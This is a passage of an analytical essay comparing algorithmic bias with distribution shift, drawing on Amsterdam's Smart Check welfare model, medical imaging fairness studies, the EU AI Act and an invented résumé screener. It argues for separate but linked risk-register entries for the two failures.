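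The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. People with non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western nationality. The city then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western nationals' applications labeled worth investigating and non-Western nationals' applications labeled not worth investigating, and less weight to the other two combinations. For example, suppose each group has 100 applications, and staff consider 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western ones worth investigating. Weights of 50/40 and 50/60 make each group count as 50 applications worth investigating, and similar weights make each count as 50 not worth investigating. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data.

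The city corrected only for nationality, which almost equalised the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The correction also widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Other groups, such as full-time parents, overlapped with the nationality groups.

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened all new applications in a live pilot. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also led to more investigations, but these did not find problems at a noticeably higher rate. The city shelved it in November 2023.

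### How far distribution shift explains the pilot

There was certainly a distribution shift. More than half of the training applications were labelled worthy of investigation, because they came from people whom officials had already picked out. In ordinary work, the city's staff flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A model trained on the first group will expect far too many problems in the second. If half the training cases were worthy, 7% of the live ones were, and nothing else changed, then a score of 0.56 in training would correspond to a real chance of about 9%:

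0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93 ≈ 0.096, and 0.096/1.096 ≈ 0.09

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low for this reason, and that the city could easily have raised it. The idea of distribution shift is useful here because it explains the excess flags and suggests a remedy. Comparing the two sets of data could also have revealed the problem before the pilot began.

But the lower share of applications worthy of investigation doesn't explain why the disparity reversed. Suppose that after reweighting, the model wrongly flags 14% of all applicants in each group, and that 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applications are worthy of investigation. Among people who don't need investigating, it then flags 35% of the non-Dutch (14 out of 40) and 26% of the Dutch (14 out of 53). If the share of worthy applications falls to 7% in both groups and those rates stay the same, the model wrongly flags about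 33% of all non-Dutch applicants and 25% of all Dutch ones. This restores the original disparity, with non-Dutch applicants worse off, whereas in the real pilot Dutch applicants were worse off.

Something else must have changed. The people who applied in the summer of 2023 may have differed from those who applied during the pandemic, in ways that affected the groups differently. That would also be a distribution shift, but nobody has demonstrated it. Or investigators may have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences. A false positive here is a flagged case that an investigator considers not worth investigating, so a change in investigators' standards would alter the measured disparity even if the applicants and the model stayed the same. Chance can also affect the results of a three-month pilot more than those from a year of data. Lighthouse Reports does not identify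 the cause, and adds that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Reweighting may have made the outcome less predictable. The weights removed a relation between nationality and the label in one set of records, and the same correction can be too strong or too weak for other records. Nobody ran the original model alongside the reweighted one in the live pilot, so we don't know what disparity the original would have produced.

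### Comparing the explanations

| System | Explanation with the most support | Main rival |
|---|---|---|
| Health-cost model | The label: spending understates illness in Black patients. | Saving money was the goal, so cost was the right label. |
| Amazon's tool | Past hiring decisions, if the models predicted hiring. | The models favoured terms that were common among male applicants, or gave rare terms unreliable weights. |
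| Language models | Training after the web-text stage, for the recent change in direction. | Newer models also learned from different text. |
| Workday's tools | None, because no published test has measured a disparity. | The alleged causes are unrepresentative staff data, employers' preferences and employers' own settings. |
| Smart Check | Distribution shift for the excess flags; recorded base rates for the first disparity. | For the reversed disparity, a change in applicants, in investigators' standards or in neither. |

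The health-cost model provides by far the strongest evidence, and it supports the view that representative data can produce bias. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the label, the share of Black patients nearly doubled. In the other cases, several things changed together or nobody measured the outcome. Smart Check comes closest to supporting the view that bias is a kind of distribution shift, but the documented shift explains the number of wrong flags, not which groups received them.

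Similar experiments could settle some of the other cases. A language model's developer could run the same name-swap test before and after tuning. Workday's customers could compare the scores of older and younger applicants for the same job with the same settings. Amsterdam could mix applications from both periods, remove the dates, and ask investigators to judge them all again. If the disparity still reversed between the periods, the city could rule out a change in the investigators' standards and look for the difference among the applicants.

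## Does a risk analysis need separate entries for bias and distribution shift?

Organisations that want to catch problems like Amsterdam's before launch often keep a *risk register*, a list of what could go wrong with a system and how staff should respond. Whether bias and distribution shift need separate entries depends on what the entries are for.

*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of risk, which combines the consequence of an event with its likelihood. That is enough to rank risks, but staff who have to act on an entry also need it to list the failure's cause, a test that would reveal the failure, a trigger (the test result at which someone must act), a remedy and a person responsible. If two failures share all five, separate entries only create paperwork. If the tests differ, a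 shared entry with only one test will leave one of the failures undetected, and if the remedies differ, staff may apply the wrong one.

Tan and colleagues also sort risks into two layers. First-order risks come from design choices and relate to the ways a system can fail, such as poor robustness when the data change. Second-order risks, such as discrimination, are the effects of those failures on the world. In this scheme, bias and distribution shift aren't the same kind of risk, because bias is an effect and distribution shift is one of its possible causes. Tan and colleagues say that practitioners can safely drop a second-order risk if their system isn't vulnerable to the first-order risk behind it. This is safe only if the risk register lists every cause. A company that listed distribution shift as the only cause of discrimination would drop discrimination from its register as soon as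 its population looked stable.

### What the tests can detect

A *shift detector* compares training data with live data. The simplest kind compares the average of each input. Another kind trains a classifier to tell training records from live ones. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the detector has found no difference.

A detector can also look for the part of the distribution that changed. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, start with a diagram of which variables influence which. For each variable, they weight the records so that its causes have the same distribution in both places, then test whether the variable still differs. If a new clinic has older patients, for example, it will also see more of the diseases of old age. Weighting by age and sex removes that effect,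 and the test asks whether

P_train(Y | A) = P_use(Y | A)

When they compared random halves of the same data, the test raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended. They warn that its power depends on the number and quality of the records, so it can identify parts of the data that have changed but can't show that the rest haven't.

Shift detectors can miss a change that affects only a small group. Suppose a company compares 1,000 training records with 1,000 live ones, and 20 in each set belong to a minority. The minority's average on some input rises by one standard deviation, while the majority's stays the same. The overall average then rises by only 0.02 standard deviations, well within the comparison's standard error of √(2/1,000), or about 0.045. If the company compares the minority's records separately, the standard error is √(2/20), or about 0.32, so a rise of one standard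 deviation stands out clearly.

Disaggregated evaluation, which compares errors between groups, does not require a second population. However, error rates can differ for reasons other than bias, and a faulty label can go unnoticed when they are equal. The groups must also be large enough for a difference to be detected. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, used synthetic data on 16 diseases in which good overall performance concealed large gaps in error rates. Whether a gap was statistically significant depended on its size relative to the smallest gap detectable for that characteristic. A finding of "no significant difference" can therefore mean that the groups have similar error rates or that one group is too small for the test to detect a gap.

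A *label audit* compares the recorded outcome with the intended one. An auditor uses a better measure of the outcome on a sample of cases and checks whether the records are equally accurate for every group. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they compared patients' costs with their chronic conditions. The audit's reliability depends on the second measure, which may have the same fault as the first.

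| Failure | Shift detector | Disaggregated evaluation against recorded outcomes | Label audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population changes. | Detects it, if the change is large enough and affects an input that the detector compares. | Can detect unequal effects, but only with outcomes from recent cases. | Misses it. |
| The same inputs come to mean a different outcome. | Misses it if it compares only inputs. | Can detect unequal effects, but only with outcomes from recent cases. | Misses it. |
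| One rule serves a small group badly. | Misses it. | Detects it, if someone has listed the group and has enough of its records. | Misses it. |
| The recorded outcome understates one group. | Misses it. | Misses or misreads it. | Detects it, if the second measure is sound. |

Tests can also fail silently. *KAISEN* includes a diagnostic meant to identify the mechanism behind a disparity. It classified all 144 cases under controlled conditions but none of the 48 in which its proxy measures were wrongly specified, and nothing in its output indicated the failure. *KAISEN* also includes a monitor for changes over time, but an alarm threshold tuned on one stable period did not work reliably on another.

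### A register for an invented résumé screener

Suppose a company uses software to screen applications for warehouse supervisor jobs. The developers trained it on 20,000 past applications to predict whether recruiters would invite each applicant to an interview. Three things can go wrong.

| | Changed applicant pool | Small group, shared model | Labels from past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | A new site attracts people from the hotel trade, who were rare in the training data. | A career gap is a bad sign for most applicants, but not for people who were caring for a relative. | Recruiters passed over suitable older applicants. |
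| **Test** | Compare each month's applications with the training set, overall and within each group. | Ask recruiters to judge a random sample without seeing the scores, then compare the model's errors by group. | Ask assessors to judge past applications again, with ages and dates removed. |
| **Trigger** | The share of any type of experience changes by 10 points. | The rate of missed applicants differs by 10 points. | Recruiters' invitation rates for suitable people differ by 10 points. |
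| **Remedy** | Send unfamiliar applications to a recruiter, and retrain once there are enough decisions about them. | Ask applicants the reason for a gap, and give the model the answer. | Train on a work test instead of recruiters' decisions. |
| **Person responsible** | The engineer who runs the system | The developer of the model | The head of recruitment |

In the case of the changed pool, suppose that among applicants recruiters would invite, the model rejects 10% of those from warehouses and 30% of those from hotels. Before the new site opened, 5% of these applicants came from hotels, so the model rejected 11% overall. Afterwards, 40% came from hotels, and it rejected 18%. The shift detector would flag the change in experience within weeks, before anyone had outcomes for the new applicants.

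The problem with carers is harder to notice. Suppose they make up 3% of the people whom recruiters would invite, and that the model rejects 45% of them and 10% of everyone else. The overall rejection rate is again about 11%, which looks the same as before the new site opened. A shift detector would not flag a change, because carers are as common among applicants as they were in the training data. In a sample of 2,000 people whom recruiters would invite, about 60 are carers, and the model rejects about 27 of them. That is enough to reveal the 35-point gap, but with only 60 carers, a gap of less than about 8 points could easily be chance, so a trigger of 5 points would produce many false alarms.

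The labels cause more trouble than the table suggests. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 applicants in each age group are suitable, and recruiters invited 360 of the suitable younger applicants, 240 of the suitable older ones and nobody else. A model that can recognise suitable applicants and infer age from the dates on a résumé gives the suitable younger applicants a score of 90% and the suitable older ones 60%. These scores are perfectly calibrated against the records in both groups. But if the company has too few interview places for all the suitable applicants, it will fill them with younger applicants first.

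Comparing error rates would make matters worse. If the company recommends everyone who scores above 50%, it recommends all 400 suitable people in each group. According to the records, 40 of the younger and 160 of the older recommendations are mistakes, because recruiters turned those people down. The false positive rate is therefore 6% for younger applicants (40 of 640) and 21% for older ones (160 of 760). A team that trusted the records would conclude that the model was too generous to older people and might raise the bar for them. The label audit would correct this, because assessors who reassessed 200 past applications from each group would find about 80 suitable people in each, of whom recruiters had invited 72 younger and 48 older ones.

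The two problems also need different remedies. Retraining on recent applications makes sense when the pool has changed, but it doesn't help carers and can entrench the faulty label. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to the EU AI Act's requirements, describes how a biased hiring system can amplify its own bias when developers retrain it on its output. In the invented company, if younger applicants fill all the places in the first year, the new records will contain no invitations to older applicants. A detector that compares outcomes as well as inputs will then raise an alarm, because the company used to invite 60% of suitable older people. An engineer who mistakes this for a change in the applicants and retrains on the new records will teach the model to reject all older people.

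### How existing schemes sort the two

Official and academic schemes mostly use separate categories for bias and distribution shift, but they draw the boundary in different places. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2022 guide to AI bias, Special Publication 1270, distinguishes systemic bias, human bias, and statistical and computational bias. It places errors from unrepresentative samples in the statistical category, so it classifies one source of distribution shift as a form of bias. The institute's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework separates the two topics, listing "valid and reliable", which includes robustness under changed conditions, and "fair – with harmful bias managed" as two characteristics of a trustworthy system.

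The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that combines risks from many published frameworks, also separates bias from distribution shift. It lists "Unequal performance across groups" under discrimination and toxicity, and "Lack of capability or robustness" under system safety, failures and limitations. The unequal performance category describes an effect and can include disparities with or without a distribution shift.

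IBM's risk atlas has two entries that seem to match bias and distribution shift, but they overlap. *Data bias risk for AI* covers historical, representational and societal biases in the data, and one of its examples is training data with too few people from minorities. *Unrepresentative data risk for AI* covers data that don't represent the underlying population or that do "not measure the phenomenon of interest". A shortage of minority patients could go under either entry. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness fits the entry on unrepresentative data, although its records matched the population and the harm was a racial disparity. A developer who used the atlas as a checklist would probably find every problem, but two developers might file the same problem under different entries and assign it to different people.

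### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for *high-risk* systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page names software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example. Article 10 of the Act deals with data. As the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page shows, its separate provisions correspond quite closely to the three entries in the invented register:

- Datasets must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. This bears on the changed applicant pool.
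- Developers must examine the data for possible biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination, and must take measures against them. This bears on the carers, if the disparity amounts to such a harm.
- Developers must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This bears on the use of recruiters' decisions as labels.

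Another provision requires data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The invented company's training set could match its applicants exactly and record every recruiter's decision correctly, which might satisfy this provision, but the company could still treat carers and older applicants badly. The Act also requires an examination for bias, so representative data alone don't show that a company has complied.

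Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and resist errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret robustness here as covering distribution shift. Article 15 also addresses bias, since it requires systems that keep learning in use to limit the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. The Act therefore sets out most duties on bias and on shift separately, but addresses the two together where one can cause the other.

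These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

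The amending law also let more developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Comparing groups often requires such data, for example on people's ethnicity or health, but EU law restricts its use. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems process it for this purpose in exceptional cases. The new Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps that permission where the processing is strictly necessary. Developers may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems, now have a similar permission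 but no new duty to look for bias. The European Union explains in the preamble that harmful bias can also result from how organisations use a system.

The permission gives companies a practical reason to name bias explicitly in a risk register. Unlike a shift detector that compares only job experience, a comparison of error rates by ethnicity needs sensitive data, and the company has to document why. An entry labelled only "distribution shift" would be a weak basis for that explanation.

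### The case for one entry

One argument for a single entry is that some methods address both risks. Worst-group training, for instance, is used both to prepare a model for an unknown future population and to improve results for the worst-served group. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, describe under-representation of some groups or conditions as a common reason why medical models do worse in use than in development. They add synthetic images of under-represented cases to the training data, aiming to improve both fairness and performance in new settings. A hospital that handled the two risks in separate projects might pay for the same work twice.

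A stronger argument is that fairness measured in one place often doesn't carry over to another. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise 26 common skin conditions, plus a category for all others, from photographs and patients' details. They used 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. On new cases from the same service, accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points, so a reviewer could reasonably have called the model fair. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap between age groups was 12.86 points.

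Their tests found changes in every part of the distribution. The Colombian patients were older than the US patients, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Three conditions differed in frequency even after accounting for age and sex. The photographs differed too. For example, among women over 65 with one type of benign growth, the median number of photographs per case was five in Colombia and three in the United States, although these figures come from only 18 and 61 cases, respectively.

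In a second experiment, Schrouff and colleagues predicted which intensive care patients would stay more than three days. They trained the model on 80% of the records from 17,641 patients in general units and kept the rest for tuning and testing. They then applied it to 10,442 patients in cardiac units of the same hospital. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, so someone monitoring only its size would have missed that the groups had changed position. The model was less accurate for people aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units, but more accurate for them in the cardiac units.

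They then adjusted the model's predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units. This reduced the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8, but widened the gap in the cardiac units to 11.4 points. A team responsible only for bias would have reported success, while the harm appeared in the cardiac units.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem on a larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using average-error training and five alternatives, and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. With average-error training, the rate at which models missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Worst-group training and some other methods could close that gap in the Boston data with little loss of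 overall performance.

Models that performed better overall in Boston also tended to perform better in other hospitals, but their fairness was much less predictable. The researchers measured the correlation between a model's fairness in Boston and its fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere very well. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three more were positive but below 0.5.

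*Predictive Representativity* (2025) tested skin cancer classifiers on images from an outside source and found serious failures in some groups despite apparently strong overall accuracy. It recommends making analysis by group a standard part of validation and risk assessment. The most practical argument for a single entry is that a test on outside data, broken down by group, checks for both bias and distribution shift.

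The remaining concern is that when responsibility is divided between two entries, a disparity can go unnoticed even if each person does their job. In the invented company, suppose women and men were equally likely to come from hotels before the new site opened. The model then missed 11% of each, and the developer's check for bias found nothing. At the new site, 60% of women and 20% of men come from hotels, so the model misses 22% of women and 14% of men. The engineer sees a change in experience, which has no obvious connection to sex, and the developer has already finished testing for bias, so nobody notices the disparity.

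### The case for two entries

The medical studies show that a distribution shift can create or change a disparity, but not that a check for shift can replace a check for disparity. Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences between hospitals in every kind of distribution they examined. A sensitive shift detector would therefore have flagged almost every hospital, including where fairness carried over almost perfectly, and staff couldn't have used it to identify which patients were at risk.

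Combining the two risks in one entry is the more dangerous mistake. If the only entry is "distribution shift" and it has one test, the company can close the entry when the test finds no change. In the invented company, this would happen with both the carers and the older applicants. Staff might correctly record that the data are representative, and readers of the register might take this as evidence that the system treats groups equally. If the only entry is "bias", staff might check for disparities before launch and never look for a fall in accuracy that affects everyone.

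A single heading with several tests would avoid these mistakes in principle, but people often run one test and skip the others. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI that classifies fetal ultrasound images. Twenty-seven tested the model on data from a medical centre that had not contributed training data, and median accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points. Only 11 compared results between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points. At least 16 studies therefore tested the model in a new setting without checking for disparities. None of the 78 set a fairness threshold in advance, so even those that looked for gaps had not decided how large a gap would require action.

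These are research papers rather than risk registers, and a hospital with a mandatory checklist might do better. Still, they are evidence against assuming that people who check whether a model works in a new place will also check which demographic groups it works for.

The shared methods are a weak reason to merge the entries. Synthetic images can help when a model was trained on too few examples of a group, but they can't correct a label that measures the wrong thing. Adjusting error rates made the age gap worse when Schrouff and colleagues moved their model to the cardiac units. The right remedy depends on the cause, so the register has to distinguish causes even if one method sometimes suits several.

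The answer is the same however the dispute over definitions is settled. Someone who regards every bias as a gap between the recorded distribution and an ideal one could call all three entries in the hypothetical register distribution shifts. The company would still need to detect changes in its applicant pool, compare errors for carers with errors for other applicants, and get a second opinion on its recruiters' decisions.

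### Separate entries with a stated link

The best arrangement is probably to keep separate entries and write into each one when its result must reopen another. This preserves the different tests and remedies while dealing with the strongest objection to separation, that disparities can fall between two teams. For the résumé screener, the link could consist of three rules:

1. When the shift detector raises an alarm, the developer repeats the comparison of errors by group on recent applications, before the engineer retrains the model.
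2. When errors differ between groups, the developer checks whether the same gap appears in test data from the training period. If it does, a later shift can't be the whole explanation. If it appears only in recent data, the engineer looks for a change within each group.
3. Before any retraining, the head of recruitment confirms that the new labels have passed an audit.

The first rule would have revealed the disparity between women and men at the new site. The third would have stopped the company from retraining on data from a year in which no older applicant received an invitation.

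Some shifts are more urgent than others for a given fairness criterion. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines what happens when base rates within groups, P(Y | A), change but the distribution of features among people with the same group and outcome, P(X | Y, A), does not. It proves that some criteria still hold after such a change, while others can drift even though the model stays the same.

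Suppose a model flags 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, in each of two groups where 20% have the disease. It flags 24% of each group, and 67% of its flags are correct. The disease then becomes twice as common in one group. The model still flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so the error rates remain equal, but it now flags 38% of that group, and 84% of those flags are correct. A hospital would have broken a promise of equal selection rates or equally reliable flags, but not a promise of equal error rates.

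An entry on bias should therefore name the criterion the organisation has chosen and the changes that could cause the model to violate it. The organisation still needs the group comparison, because it could rely on this knowledge only after establishing that nothing except the base rates had changed. In the skin and intensive care examples, several parts of the distribution changed together.

Testing a model at a new site can also help separate the causes of a disparity. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) uses a generative model to measure how closely each patient at a new hospital resembles those in a model's training data. It then reports performance separately for patients who match the training population. In several comparisons, a conventional test suggested that a model did not work well at the new hospital, but the results for matched patients differed.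 Prediction errors also increased as patients became less similar to the training population. If an organisation also reported these results by demographic group, it could see whether a disparity was concentrated among dissimilar patients, which would suggest a shift, or also affected similar ones.

Repeating the group comparison after every alarm requires recent cases with reliable outcomes, and the company can get these only if recruiters judge some applications without seeing the scores. It may also require sensitive data that European companies have to delete once they have corrected a bias. A company that corrects a disparity in March and sees its applicant pool change in September may have to collect the data again. Schrouff and colleagues recommend gathering data early from the places where developers expect to use a system, which would let a company run the first comparisons before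 the system rejects anyone.
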